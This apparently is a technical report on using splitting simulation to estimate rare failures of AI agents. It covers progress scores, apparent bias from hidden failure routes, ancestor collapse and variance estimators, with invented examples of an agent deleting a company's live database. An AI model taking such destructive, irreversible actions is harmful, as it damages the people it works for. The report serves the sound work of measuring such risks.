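# How to tell from inside a splitting run that the progress score is inadequate

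## What is a splitting run, and what does the progress score decide?

Splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a rare event. It goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, and nuclear physicists first used it to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield that absorbs almost all of it. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, list telecommunication networks and air traffic among its later uses. In this report, the rare event is a failure by an AI agent, such as deleting a company's live database. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task step by step, issuing commands and reading the results.

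The obvious way to measure how often this happens is to run the agent many times and count the failures. If the failure has probability p, the relative error of the count over M independent runs is the square root of (1 − p)/(Mp). For a one-in-a-million failure, a million runs produce one failure on average, and getting the error down to 10% takes about a hundred million runs. Each run is a full agent task with all its model calls. Such rare failures still matter because, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can turn up many times.

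### One run, step by step

Splitting spends its effort on the runs that seem to be heading for trouble. Call the record of an agent acting in its environment, complete or partial, a trajectory. A progress score gives each partial trajectory a number that is supposed to say how near it is to the failure (the older literature calls it an importance function or a reaction coordinate). Thresholds of the score are called levels, and the last level is the failure itself. A run then goes like this:

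1. Start N independent trajectories from the beginning of the task.
2. Let each one go on until it reaches the first level or ends. When one reaches the level, save a checkpoint, which is the full state of agent and environment at that moment. Drop the rest.
3. Copy the checkpoints until there are N trajectories again, and let every copy continue with fresh randomness towards the next level.
4. Repeat until the last level.
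5. Multiply the survival fractions, that is, the share of trajectories at each stage that reached the next level.

The multiplication works because a trajectory must pass every level before it reaches the failure. The probability of failure is therefore the chance of reaching level one, times the chance of reaching level two given level one, and so on. If no trajectory reaches the next level at some stage, the run is extinct and the estimate is zero.

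In an invented example, an agent does maintenance on a server, the failure is deleting the live database, and N is 1,000.

| Stage ends when the agent | Started | Survived | Survival fraction | Copies of each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finds the administrator password | 1,000 | 40 | 0.040 | 25 |
| logs in to the live system | 1,000 | 50 | 0.050 | 20 |
| writes a deletion command | 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 | 40 |
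| executes it | 1,000 | 20 | 0.020 | none |

The product, estimated from 4,000 partial trajectories, is one in a million. With 4,000 plain runs instead, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been about 0.4%.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, a paper on outages in wireless networks, López and Azarbahram (2026) use a rough formula for the relative variance of the estimate. They sum (1 − p)/(pN) over the stages, where p is the survival fraction of each stage. Here the sum is 0.131, which gives a relative error of about 36%. Plain simulation would need about 7.6 million runs to match that. But the formula ignores any dependence between stages, as López and Azarbahram acknowledge. This is a large omission because the 25 copies of one checkpoint share everything that happened before it, so if that checkpoint was a dead end, all 25 copies are too.

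As López and Azarbahram explain, the method requires a simulator that one can stop and restart from a saved state, and that draws new randomness at each restart. Most network simulators meet these requirements easily, but meeting them is harder with agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) names irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as an obstacle to repeated runs, so in practice the agent's environment has to be a sandbox that one can snapshot and restore.

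It also matters where the checkpoints come from. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a related practice in which evaluators prepare a state at each milestone of a dangerous task and start the agent there. To draw conclusions about deployment, the evaluators have to assume that the agent succeeds at least as often from the prepared states as from any state it would reach by itself, and the evaluation does not test this. A splitting run needs no such assumption, because its checkpoints come from the agent's own trajectories, in the proportions in which the agent produced them.

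### Fixed and adaptive levels

The example used fixed levels, chosen before the run. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that, under simplifying assumptions, the best survival fraction is about 0.135 at every level, which means seven levels for a one-in-a-million event. By the rough formula, seven equal stages of 1,000 trajectories would reduce the error in the example from 36% to about 21%, but would take 7,000 partial trajectories instead of the four-stage run's 4,000. However, the survival fractions aren't known in advance, so nobody knows where to put the levels.

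Adaptive splitting sets its levels during the run, using the trajectories' scores. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) study the standard version in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*. The algorithm runs n trajectories to their end and records the highest score each one attained. In each round, it sets the level at the highest of the k lowest scores, discards those k trajectories, and replaces them with copies of the others. Each copy keeps the original's path up to the moment it first rose above the level, then continues afresh from there. Every round multiplies the estimate by 1 − k/n, so after J rounds it is (1 − k/n)^J, with a small correction at the end if k is larger than one. Because each level is a quantile of the current scores, the same fraction of trajectories survives every round.

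In the extreme variant k is one, and the algorithm replaces a single trajectory at a time. With 100 trajectories, it takes about 1,375 replacements to reach a probability p of one in a million. Bréhier and colleagues show that this choice is best for both variance and computing time, at least in their idealised case, where every replacement is a perfect independent draw from all the trajectories that pass the level. Leaving aside sorting, the work for a given accuracy then grows like (ln p)² − ln p, compared with 1/p for plain simulation. When p is one in a million, the first expression is about 205 and the second is a million. Replacements are not perfect independent draws with real agents, so this saving is best read as the most that splitting could achieve.

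*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive levels to language models. It sets each threshold from the current distribution of scores and multiplies the survival fractions in the same way. However, its duplicates become distinct through small random changes that the algorithm accepts or rejects, whereas copies of an agent's trajectory would continue from a checkpoint. Experience with one kind of copying may therefore not carry over to the other.

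### Right on average, whatever the score

A bad score does not bias the estimate. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a correctly implemented run gives the true probability on average for any score and any number of trajectories.

The score only decides which trajectories the algorithm copies, and copying doesn't change the final answer on average. At the first level of the example, each of the 40 survivors stands for one thousandth of all the agent's behaviour, so together they stand for 0.04 of it. After copying there are 1,000 trajectories, which together still stand for 0.04. The 960 that the algorithm dropped had stopped short of the level, so none of them contained the failure. Continuing the run doesn't change the answer on average either, because the algorithm doesn't alter the agent, and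 each copy fails with exactly the probability its checkpoint had. So the expected final answer, given everything up to now, starts at the true probability and then rises and falls by chance, with no tendency in either direction. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Adaptive levels need more care because the algorithm uses the trajectories to choose each level. The proof requires that this choice depend only on what the trajectories did up to that level. If the code mishandles ties between scores, the theorem no longer applies, and the resulting bias can be large. When ties are handled properly, tests support the theorem. In the 2018 paper's tests on a one-dimensional problem, the number of trajectories ranged from 10 to 200 and k from 1 to 20. The averages over six million runs all lay between 3.596 and 3.60 in ten thousand, in agreement with 600 million plain simulations.

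The score does control the spread of the estimates around that average. L'Ecuyer and colleagues tried several scores on two queues in series, where the event is that the second queue grows to 30 customers before the system empties, which has a probability of about 1.3 in a billion. A score based on how many steps remained cut the variance roughly ten-million-fold compared with plain simulation. A score that counted only the customers in the second queue did significantly worse, although it seems reasonable given how the event is defined. They warn that this score can be worse than no splitting at all if the first queue is the slower of the two. In that case, the second queue usually overflows only after the first has filled up, but the score favours trajectories in which the first stays short.

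An estimator can be right on average and still come out too low in nearly every run, if rare, very high estimates make up most of the average. This effect, called apparent bias, makes the theorem less reassuring than it seems.

A common measure of spread is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be equivalent to the weighted ones. The usual formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, so four samples with weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 are equivalent to about 1.06 equally weighted samples. The measure is standard in importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting. Importance sampling alters the agent so that it fails more often, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size while they train their altered model, to detect unstable weights.

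The effective sample size formula is useless when applied naively to a splitting run. All 1,000 copies at a level carry the same weight, so the formula returns 1,000 even if the copies descend from a handful of checkpoints. A sensible effective sample size for splitting has to discount for shared history. In either method, it describes only the samples that were drawn, so it doesn't reflect a way of failing that no sample took.

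### The ideal score

The ideal score for a partial trajectory would be the true probability that it will end in the failure, which physicists call the committor. With this score, every trajectory exactly at a level of one in a thousand would have that chance of failing, however it got there. It would therefore make no difference which of them the algorithm copied.

In the invented database example, two trajectories have the same score because both have logged in to the live system, but one agent is trying to read a log file while the other is halfway through a clean-up script with the wrong path in it. If two of the 50 survivors are of the second kind, nearly everything that follows depends on those two, and a run that happens to contain none of them will produce a much smaller estimate.

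Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese reach the same conclusion by analysing the variance in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*. They show that in a two-stage run, the score affects the variance of the second survival fraction only through how much the chance of success varies among the saved states. This contribution is zero when all the saved states have the same chance of success. Extending the argument to any number of stages gives their rule that the chance of reaching any later level should not depend on which of a level's saved states a trajectory starts from. Any increasing function of the ideal score works equally well because it ranks trajectories identically, so a score has to get the order right but need not be a calibrated probability.

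The argument for the ideal score assumes that trajectories land exactly on a level. L'Ecuyer and colleagues call this optimistic, and an agent can jump well past a level with a single command. Even with the ideal score, some chance variation remains for any finite number of trajectories.

The bigger problem is that nobody has the ideal score. Its value at the start of the task is p, the number we are trying to estimate. For language models, Yang and colleagues express the ideal score of a partial text as the probability-weighted average of the scores of all its one-token extensions. Computing this exactly means covering every possible continuation, and even GPT-2 Small, an old, tiny model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Learning the score from examples runs into the original difficulty, because plain runs produce only about one positive example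 per 1/p attempts. Every score in use is therefore a guess, whether it is a checklist of milestones, a trained classifier or another model's rating.

### Ground truth

The clean way to check the guess is to compare the splitting estimate with a reference estimate from a very large number of plain trajectories. The 2018 paper did this on a two-dimensional physics problem, again with 600 million simulations. The two methods agreed at probabilities of about 2.8%, 0.2% and 1.6 in 100,000. At the next setting, the event was too rare for plain simulation to give a reliable estimate, so only the splitting estimates were left. In general, plain simulation stops providing a reliable reference at about the point where splitting becomes worth using.

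Yang and colleagues avoided this problem for language models by constructing more than 300 events whose probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, they could estimate independently. This took so much sampling that they were limited to models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Their events are also properties of text that a model writes from a fixed prompt, without acting in an environment. No comparable set of reference probabilities seems to exist yet for agents that take many steps in an environment, so anyone who splits an agent's trajectories has to judge the score mostly from the records of the run.

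## How can a bad score give a wrong answer that looks sound?

Splitting is proven to be right on average over an endless series of runs, but an evaluator makes perhaps ten. How misleading those ten can be depends on the score, although *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) notes that the variance is finite under any score. The worst cases arise when an agent can reach the failure in more than one way and the score ranks the most important of these ways low until late.

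### A constructed example

This example is invented and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. An agent again does maintenance on a server, and the failure is deleting the live database. The score counts how many of five steps the agent has taken: finding the administrator password, logging in to the live system, switching off write protection, writing a deletion command and executing it. Each stage of a run has 100 trajectories.

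On the visible route, the agent knows it is working on the live system. It takes each of the five steps with probability 0.1, so this route contributes 0.1^5 = 0.00001 to the probability of failure.

There is also a hidden route. One time in a thousand, the agent finds the password while mistaking the live database for a test copy. Deleting a test copy is routine, so the agent then always takes the next three steps. Only a confirmation prompt showing the database's name can stop it, and one time in ten it confirms anyway. This route contributes 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The true probability is therefore 0.00011, and ten elevenths of it comes from the hidden route.

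The two kinds of trajectory have the same score at the first level because the score counts only the steps taken. The chance that none of 100 trajectories enters the hidden route is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 90%. Runs that miss this route have survival fractions near 0.10 at every level and give an estimate of about 0.00001, one-eleventh of the true value.

In the other runs, usually a single trajectory enters the hidden route. It reaches the first level along with about ten ordinary ones, so the survival fraction is 0.11, hardly different from before. Copying then turns that one trajectory into about nine out of 100. All nine pass the second level, and so do about nine of the other 91. By the third level, most of the surviving trajectories are on the hidden route.

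| Level | Survival fraction if the run misses the hidden route | Survival fraction with one entry | Hidden share of that run's survivors | True hidden share at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 91% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 99% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99% | 91% |
| Estimate | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | | |

These are expected values, and real runs would scatter around them.

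Suppose that an evaluator makes ten runs and one of them enters the hidden route. Nine runs give estimates of about 0.00001, with steady survival fractions. The tenth gives an estimate a hundred times larger, and its survival fractions jump from 0.11 to 0.92 and back to 0.10. The evaluator has to keep the tenth run, even though it looks like a bug, and combine all ten by their plain mean. That mean is 0.00011, which is correct, while the mean of the other nine is eleven times too low. The median of all ten is just as wrong as the mean of the nine. It is sensible to read the tenth run's trajectories in case there is a bug, but if its failures are genuine, it is the most informative of the ten.

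All ten runs miss the hidden route 37% of the time, and then no outlier reveals the problem. By the rough variance formula, each run has a relative error of about 67%, so the usual 95% interval around the mean of ten runs goes from about 0.6 to 1.4 in 100,000, while the true value is 11 in 100,000. It takes about 30 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one enters the hidden route. A single run with 1,000 trajectories also misses the route 37% of the time, because the chance of finding it depends on the total number of independent trajectories at the start.

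### Apparent bias

A bad score can give a wrong answer that looks sound through an effect called apparent bias. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, took the term from work on importance sampling and explained how the effect arises in splitting. If the most likely path to the final level crosses an intermediate level at a different place from where trajectories are most likely to reach that level, splitting makes many copies at the wrong place. Few trajectories arrive where copies would be useful.

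They also prove a limit theorem for the case where trajectories rarely enter the intermediate level through a certain set of states, but nearly all the trajectories that go on to the failure have passed through that set. If the event becomes rarer and the number of runs grows too slowly for any trajectory to be likely to enter through the set, then with probability approaching one, the estimate is too low by an arbitrarily large factor. The reason is the same as in the constructed example. A run with no entry through the set gives a fair estimate of the probability of failing in some other way, which is a small part of the total.

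To see how large the errors could be, Glasserman and colleagues simulated two queues in series, for which they could compute the true probabilities by solving linear equations. In one case, their levels did not account for the build-up of the first queue, the mistake that L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn about. Each simulation took 16 hours on a workstation and covered about 12 billion arrivals and departures. The estimates for the rarest events were orders of magnitude too low, in one instance by five. The measured relative error did grow as the event became rarer, which gave some warning. In a second case, the levels matched how the queues build up, and the estimates were much better. Even so, at one setting the 99% interval was far from the true value.

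The error bar doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated from the same runs as the estimate, and runs that missed the hidden route contain no information about it. In the constructed example, the true standard deviation of a single run is about three times the true probability. Ten runs that all miss the route would show a standard deviation more than forty times smaller than the true one. Bréhier and colleagues describe the same effect in their experiments, where the measured variance dramatically underestimates the true variance if there are too few runs.

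If the runs' estimates are all nonnegative, the standard error of their mean can't exceed the mean, and equals it only when a single run supplies the whole total. The usual 95% interval therefore never extends beyond about three times the mean, so it could not have covered an elevenfold error or one of five orders of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when judging estimators for language models. The altered model they sample from may rarely produce some of the trajectories that matter, so a finite set of test runs can miss the rare, large errors that dominate the mean squared error. Instead of the mean squared error, they report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated runs. On the constructed example, this measure would be about one order of magnitude, which fairly describes the accuracy of a single run. But computing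 it requires a reference probability, which an ordinary run doesn't have.

### How bad can the variance get?

In theory, a bad score can do only limited harm in splitting, because no weight can exceed one. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis*, by Dean and Dupuis, contrasts this with importance sampling, where a single sample can carry an enormous weight and the instability may not show until the user has generated massive amounts of data. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) gives a sharper limit. As the number of trajectories grows, the variance under the worst possible score is at most twice that of plain simulation with the same number of trajectories.

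This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people use splitting where plain simulation is hopeless, and the two methods fail differently. One run in the constructed example uses 500 partial trajectories. If the evaluator did 500 plain runs of the agent instead, about 95% of the time they would see no failures and conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which is true. The splitting run has lower variance, but nine times out of ten it returns a definite number that is eleven times too low.

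Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate mostly leads to false alarms and misdirected auditing. When there is a hidden route, the typical run underestimates the probability.

### The two-channel experiment

The best-controlled demonstration is in the paper by Bréhier and colleagues that contains the unbiasedness proof. They simulated a particle in a two-dimensional energy landscape. At each step the particle slides a little downhill and receives a random kick. The landscape has two deep wells, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The particle starts just beside the left well, and the rare event is that it reaches the right well before falling back into the left one.

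Two channels connect the wells. The lower one crosses a pass near (0, −0.5), and the upper one goes through a third, shallow well near (0, 1.5). A colder particle gets weaker kicks, so it crosses less often. At the three temperatures tested, the probability of crossing ranged from roughly two in a billion to less than one in ten billion.

The paper compares three scores: the distance from the left well, the closeness to the right well, and the horizontal position. All three look reasonable for a journey from left to right. Each run had 100 trajectories and replaced them one at a time. The paper uses up to six million independent runs per score, far more than would be practical with an AI agent.

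With that many runs, we can see which ones the average depends on. At the warmest setting, the mean estimate under the horizontal score was 1.8 in a billion. Removing the 1,000 largest estimates, or one run in 6,000, lowered it to 0.48 in a billion. Under the distance score, removing the 1,000 largest lowered the mean only from 1.7 to 1.5 in a billion. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few extreme values contribute so much to its mean.

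The explanation lies in the channels. Bréhier and colleagues sorted the runs with non-zero estimates by the channel that their successful trajectories had used. At the warmest setting, two million runs per score gave these results:

| Channel used by the successful trajectories | Share of runs, distance score | Mean estimate | Share of runs, horizontal score | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
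| Upper only | 45% | 2.7 in a billion | 0.08% | 2,300 in a billion |
| Both | 3% | 3.0 in a billion | 2% | 0.59 in a billion |
| Lower only | 52% | 2.3 in a billion | 98% | 0.55 in a billion |

Under the distance score, runs give similar estimates whichever channel they end up in, even though a run nearly always ends up with only one. This score did leave more runs extinct. Under the horizontal score, 98% of the runs used only the lower channel, and the few that used only the upper one gave estimates about 4,000 times larger. A particle heading for the upper channel first has to climb, which moves it little horizontally, so the algorithm tends to drop it early.

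Runs with the distance score estimated the probability of the upper channel at 1.2 in a billion and the lower channel at 0.52 in a billion, so the upper channel is the more important one. The typical run with the horizontal score gave 0.55 in a billion, which is accurate for the lower channel alone but about three times too low for the total. Someone who made 100 runs with the horizontal score would have about a 92% chance of getting no run from the 0.08%.

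The effect grew as the event became rarer. At the coldest of the three settings, removing the 1,000 largest estimates divided the mean by about six under the horizontal score and by about fourteen under the score based on closeness to the right well. Before the removal, the mean under the closeness score was about twice the means under the other two scores, even after six million runs. Apparent bias can go in either direction, because the average is too low until one of the rare large estimates turns up, and then it can jump above the true value.

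Even with the ideal score, a typical run would give an estimate that is somewhat too low. As the number of trajectories n grows and the event becomes correspondingly rarer, the distribution of the estimate approaches a log-normal whose median is the true probability p multiplied by exp(−|ln p|/2n). For a probability of 1.7 in a billion and 100 trajectories, the median run would be about 10% too low. The typical run under the horizontal score was about 70% too low, so most of the shortfall is due to the score.

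A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. It uses another landscape, where one parameter controls whether one or two routes connect the wells. With one route, all four scores tested gave similar fluctuations. With two routes and roughly the same probability, the horizontal score gave much larger fluctuations than the other three, which treat the two routes symmetrically. The small probability therefore can't be the cause of the larger fluctuations.

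Bréhier and colleagues conclude that, when there are several channels, their relative likelihood changes little from level to level under a good score. The score in the constructed example badly violates this condition, because the hidden route's share rises from 1% at the first level to 91% at the fourth (last column of the table).

### Where the spread is largest

Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that when a score neglects one of two routes, the estimates vary a lot from run to run only within a certain range of temperatures. They used nearly the same landscape with a wider range of temperatures. When it is warm, most crossings take the lower channel, which is shorter but has the higher barrier. When it is cold, barrier height matters more than path length, and most crossings take the upper channel.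 The switch happens gradually around an inverse temperature of 5.

The variation between runs in the number of replacement rounds was scaled so that theory predicts a value of one for a perfect algorithm. With the ideal score, this scaled variation stayed close to one at all temperatures. With the horizontal score, it rose far above one and peaked where the dominant channel changes. Increasing the number of trajectories, up to 50,000, did not remove the peak.

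The behaviour at colder settings is more worrying, because the scaled variance returned to one, as if the score were fine, while the typical estimate moved further from the truth, eventually by more than a factor of ten. Rolland and Simonnet could identify the source of the error because it grew at about the rate expected if the algorithm were estimating the probability of the lower channel alone. This doesn't contradict the unbiasedness theorem. They averaged the number of rounds, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the estimates, and a rare, very high estimate barely affects such an average. More trajectories only postponed the problem. In their data on how long crossings take, the algorithm went back to selecting the wrong channel at a low enough temperature, however many trajectories they used.

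In the constructed example, the harder the hidden route is to enter, the more likely the runs are to agree on a wrong answer, even if the route's contribution stays at 0.0001. If the agent enters it with a chance of 0.01 and then fails with a chance of 0.01, about 63% of runs contain the route, and ten runs will clearly disagree. With the original numbers, ten runs all miss it 37% of the time. If the agent enters with a chance of 0.0001 and then fails for certain, ten runs all miss it 90% of the time and agree on the wrong answer. So a large spread between runs is good evidence that something is wrong, but a small spread could mean either that the score is good or that every run missed the same route.

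### Would the user notice?

Some experienced users of splitting worry less about bad scores. Bouchet, Rolland and Simonnet (2018), in *A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations*, used adaptive splitting to study how bands of wind appear and disappear in a simplified model of Jupiter's atmosphere. They write that a bad score can stop the algorithm from producing transitions efficiently, and that this is "immediately noticed by the user". But they make an exception for systems with several sets of transition paths, such as the two channels in the 2014 paper that two of them wrote, and recommend using several scores to compute the different sets independently.

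The two views are compatible because the effect of a bad score depends on the number of routes. If there is only one, a score that ranks trajectories badly along it will make copies of trajectories that lead to dead ends, and the run will have difficulty reaching the failure or go extinct. There is no second route that could supply a plausible but incomplete answer. The second landscape of Bréhier and colleagues is consistent with this, since it had a single route and the choice of score made little difference. If there are two or more routes, the run can succeed on the one that the score ranks highly, and then the user sees no sign of a problem.

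It is hard to establish which case applies. Bouchet and colleagues found that 80% of the direct transitions from two jets to three stayed within a narrow tube, which suggests a single set of paths. But the splitting algorithm had produced these transitions, and it would also have produced a narrow tube if it had missed a second set. A direct simulation provided an independent check, and its five such transitions looked similar, but this check was possible only at the noisiest setting. At the quietest one, collecting 1,000 transitions directly would have taken about 2,050 years of computing on 200 processors, compared with 3.4 days with splitting. In the two-channel landscape, the dominant route changed as the noise fell, so a check at a noisy setting can't establish what happens at a quiet one.

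For AI agents, a failure seems more likely to have several possible routes than one. An agent with access to a server can delete a database through a deliberate command, a badly written script, a mistaken restore from backup or a confusion between two machines. A score based on one of these routes may rank the others low until the last step. This is a guess from how agents work, as no published experiment seems to have measured how a multi-step agent's failure probability divides between routes. If the guess is right, an evaluator should not expect a bad score to show up as runs that go badly. Using a separate score for each route would help, but only for routes that somebody has already thought of.

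## How few surviving ancestors are too few?

Copies in a splitting run share a history, so all the final trajectories may descend from a handful of the starting ones. This is called ancestor collapse, and it is easy to detect. It is harder to say how many ancestors should survive, because most are lost even with the ideal score.

### Keeping the record

You can give each starting trajectory a number and let every copy inherit its original's number. Lee and Whiteley (2016) call these numbers Eve indices in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*. Olsson and Douc (2017) point out in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* that maintaining them takes one extra line of code. It also requires no extra model calls.

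At each level, a run should report how many distinct ancestors the surviving trajectories have and what share of the survivors belongs to the largest family. The share matters because ten surviving ancestors are little better than one if a single ancestor accounts for 95% of the trajectories.

If only one ancestor is left, the run should also report where its lineages merge, which is the last step that all the surviving trajectories share. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to reach the failure. With the same ancestor count, the final trajectories are still nearly independent if they share only the first two steps, but if they share the first 35, the run has found one failure and resampled its last five steps many times. Adaptive splitting makes the first case common, because its early levels are low and many copies diverge from their originals almost immediately.

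### What the ideal score would leave

With the ideal score, all trajectories at a level have the same chance of failing, so families die out only by luck. The baseline below is an original calculation of how many are lost this way. The mathematics is standard in population genetics, where the same process is called the Moran model.

Take adaptive splitting with N trajectories and one replacement per round. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so reaching a probability p takes about N ln(1/p) rounds. Now start from the end and trace the lineages backwards. Suppose that k distinct lineages remain at some point. Going back one more round, two of them merge if the new copy and its original both belong to those k. With the ideal score, both are random picks, so the chance is k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)), or about (k/N)². Each round therefore lowers k by about (k/N)² on average, which is the same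 as raising 1/k by about 1/N². After N ln(1/p) rounds, 1/k has grown from 1/N to (1 + ln(1/p))/N. The expected number of surviving ancestors is therefore about

N / (1 + ln(1/p)).

This approximation is good when N is large. The table gives the exact averages for the same model.

| Trajectories | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
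| 100 | 13 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 127 | 68 | 46 |

A run that ends with 7 of 100 ancestors for a one-in-a-million event has done as well as the ideal score would. The standard deviation is about 1.5, so anything from 4 to 10 is ordinary. With 1,000 trajectories, the ideal score would leave about 68 ancestors on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.

Large families are ordinary too. In this model, given the number of surviving ancestors, every way of dividing the final trajectories among them is equally likely. The largest family therefore holds, on average, about 37% of the trajectories when there are seven surviving ancestors and about 75% when there are two.

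Fixed levels need a different baseline, because the number of survivors varies from level to level and can be small. The easiest way to get it is a simulation without an agent. The simulation starts with N labels, randomly picks as many survivors as the real run had at its first level, copies them the way the real run did, and repeats these steps for each level through the last. A few thousand repetitions take seconds and show the range of surviving ancestor counts that luck alone produces.

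In the maintenance example with 1,000 trajectories, the four levels had 40, 50, 25 and 20 survivors. Random picking leaves, on average, about 40, 29, 16 and 11 distinct ancestors at those levels. Someone who applied the adaptive formula to this run would expect 68 and raise a false alarm. The count could not have exceeded 40, because only 40 trajectories reached the first level.

If the real count is lower than in nearly all the simulations, some families probably had better prospects than others at the same level, which would not happen with the ideal score. However, a low count can also occur with the ideal score, because trajectories that jump past a level still have somewhat unequal prospects. This makes the simulated counts a little too high.

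A normal count is weaker evidence. In the constructed example, the runs that miss the hidden route lose ancestors exactly as the baseline predicts, because all their trajectories have equal prospects. The run that finds the route ends with one dominant family instead.

### Two ancestors out of twenty

The paper on the two-channel landscape includes a small run of 20 trajectories that looks like a clear case of collapse, because all 20 final trajectories descended from only two ancestors. The run used the horizontal score and a higher temperature than the large experiments.

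To apply the baseline, we need the probability of crossing at that setting. The logarithms of the paper's estimates for three colder settings fall nearly on a straight line when plotted against inverse temperature, and extending the line gives a probability of about 6 in ten million. The simple formula predicts 1.3 surviving ancestors at that probability, but it isn't accurate for as few as 20 trajectories. The exact calculation gives one surviving ancestor in 44% of runs, two in 48%, and three or more in 8%.

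Two ancestors are therefore about as many as we could expect even from the ideal score, so this count adds no evidence against the horizontal score. Millions of other runs show that the horizontal score is bad. With 20 trajectories and an event this rare, the number of surviving ancestors can hardly distinguish a good score from a bad one.

The same paper's larger runs are more informative. For 100 trajectories at the warmest of the three main settings, the baseline is about five ancestors. The upper channel carries about 70% of the probability, so five independent lineages would include both channels more than 80% of the time. Under the distance score, only 3% of the successful runs included both. These runs therefore seem to have kept far fewer lineages than the ideal score would have, even though their estimates were fairly steady. So a count below the baseline shows that the score isn't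 ideal, but it doesn't show that the estimate is badly wrong.

### An error bar from the family sizes

Family sizes can also be used to estimate the run's variance. Lee and Whiteley showed how to do this for particle filters, which are algorithms that keep a population of simulated histories and repeatedly copy those with large weights. Splitting is the case in which a trajectory's weight is one if it reached the level and zero otherwise.

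For a splitting run with N trajectories per stage, their estimator of the relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) reduces to

V = 1 − (N/(N − 1))^(n+1) × (1 − S).

Here n is the number of times the run copied its trajectories. S is the sum of the squared family shares, counting only the trajectories that ended in the failure. The formula comes from comparing two ways to estimate the square of the probability:

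- The 1 stands for the square of the run's own estimate, after dividing everything by that square. It uses all pairs of failed trajectories, including pairs that share a history.
- 1 − S is the chance that two failed trajectories, picked at random with replacement, have different ancestors. Only these pairs provide independent evidence.
- The factor in front corrects for luck. When N trajectories each pick a parent at random, two of them pick the same one with probability 1/N even if all the parents are equally good. Without the correction, a run would look worse merely for having more levels.

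In the maintenance example, the run copied three times and 20 trajectories failed. With random survival, V averages about 0.12, a relative error of 35%, which is close to the 36% from the rough variance formula. The two estimates should agree when trajectories at the same level have equal prospects, so a V far above the formula's value suggests that the score is inadequate. If 14 of the 20 failed trajectories had one common ancestor and the other six each had a different one, S would be 0.505, V would be about 0.50, and the relative error would be 71%, about twice the rough formula's figure.

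With N of 100, six rounds of copying and two families of equal size, the factor is about 1.073 and S is 0.5, so V is about 0.46 and the relative error is about 68%. With only one ancestor left, S is 1 and V is 1, its maximum, whatever the other numbers are. The true relative variance might be 1.1 or 1,000, and V would still be 1, so a V near 1 is best read as meaning that the error is at least as large as the estimate.

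This ceiling matters in practice. One of Lee and Whiteley's test problems was a sequence of 100 noisy observations of a hidden quantity, with known exact answers. For large N, the relative variance is about 295/N. With 100 particles that would be nearly 3, three times the maximum value of V. V became accurate as N grew, which they checked with 10,000 repeated runs at each value of N.

Lee and Whiteley turn this into a stopping rule. They run the algorithm, double N if V is above a chosen threshold, and repeat until V is between zero and the threshold. They then make one fresh run with that N and report its estimate. The lower limit is there because V can be slightly negative when the families are unusually even by chance. In their tests, the actual variance was close to the threshold. The rule would fail for an agent with a hidden route, because runs that miss the route have a low V, so the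 doubling would stop too early.

Lee and Whiteley prove that V times the square of the run's estimate equals the true variance on average, for any N of at least two. But as with the estimate itself, that average depends on the rare runs with very large estimates. Someone with several runs should therefore multiply each V by the square of that run's estimate, average the products, and divide by the square of the mean estimate, rather than average the V values directly. For the ten runs of the constructed example, this gives a relative standard deviation of about 2.9 for a single run, close to the true value of three. Without the one run that found the hidden route, it would give well under one.

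The evaluator can also compute V for a single route, by counting only the failures that came by that route and using the family shares among them. A third test by Lee and Whiteley shows why this could be useful. Its target distribution had two well-separated peaks with 30% and 70% of the probability. The algorithm estimated the total accurately, but its estimate of the average position, which depends on how the probability divides between the peaks, had about ten times the variance that independent draws would have given. An evaluator could likewise have a sound overall failure rate but little idea of which route causes most of the failures.

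### Tracing only recent ancestors

Full ancestor tracing becomes useless in long runs because the whole population eventually descends from one starter. Olsson and Douc studied the related estimator of Chan and Lai, which gives an error bar for averages over the final population, such as the share of failures that involve a certain command. When only one ancestor is left, that error bar shrinks to zero. This is worse than a V of 1, because the run appears perfectly precise when it has the least independent evidence.

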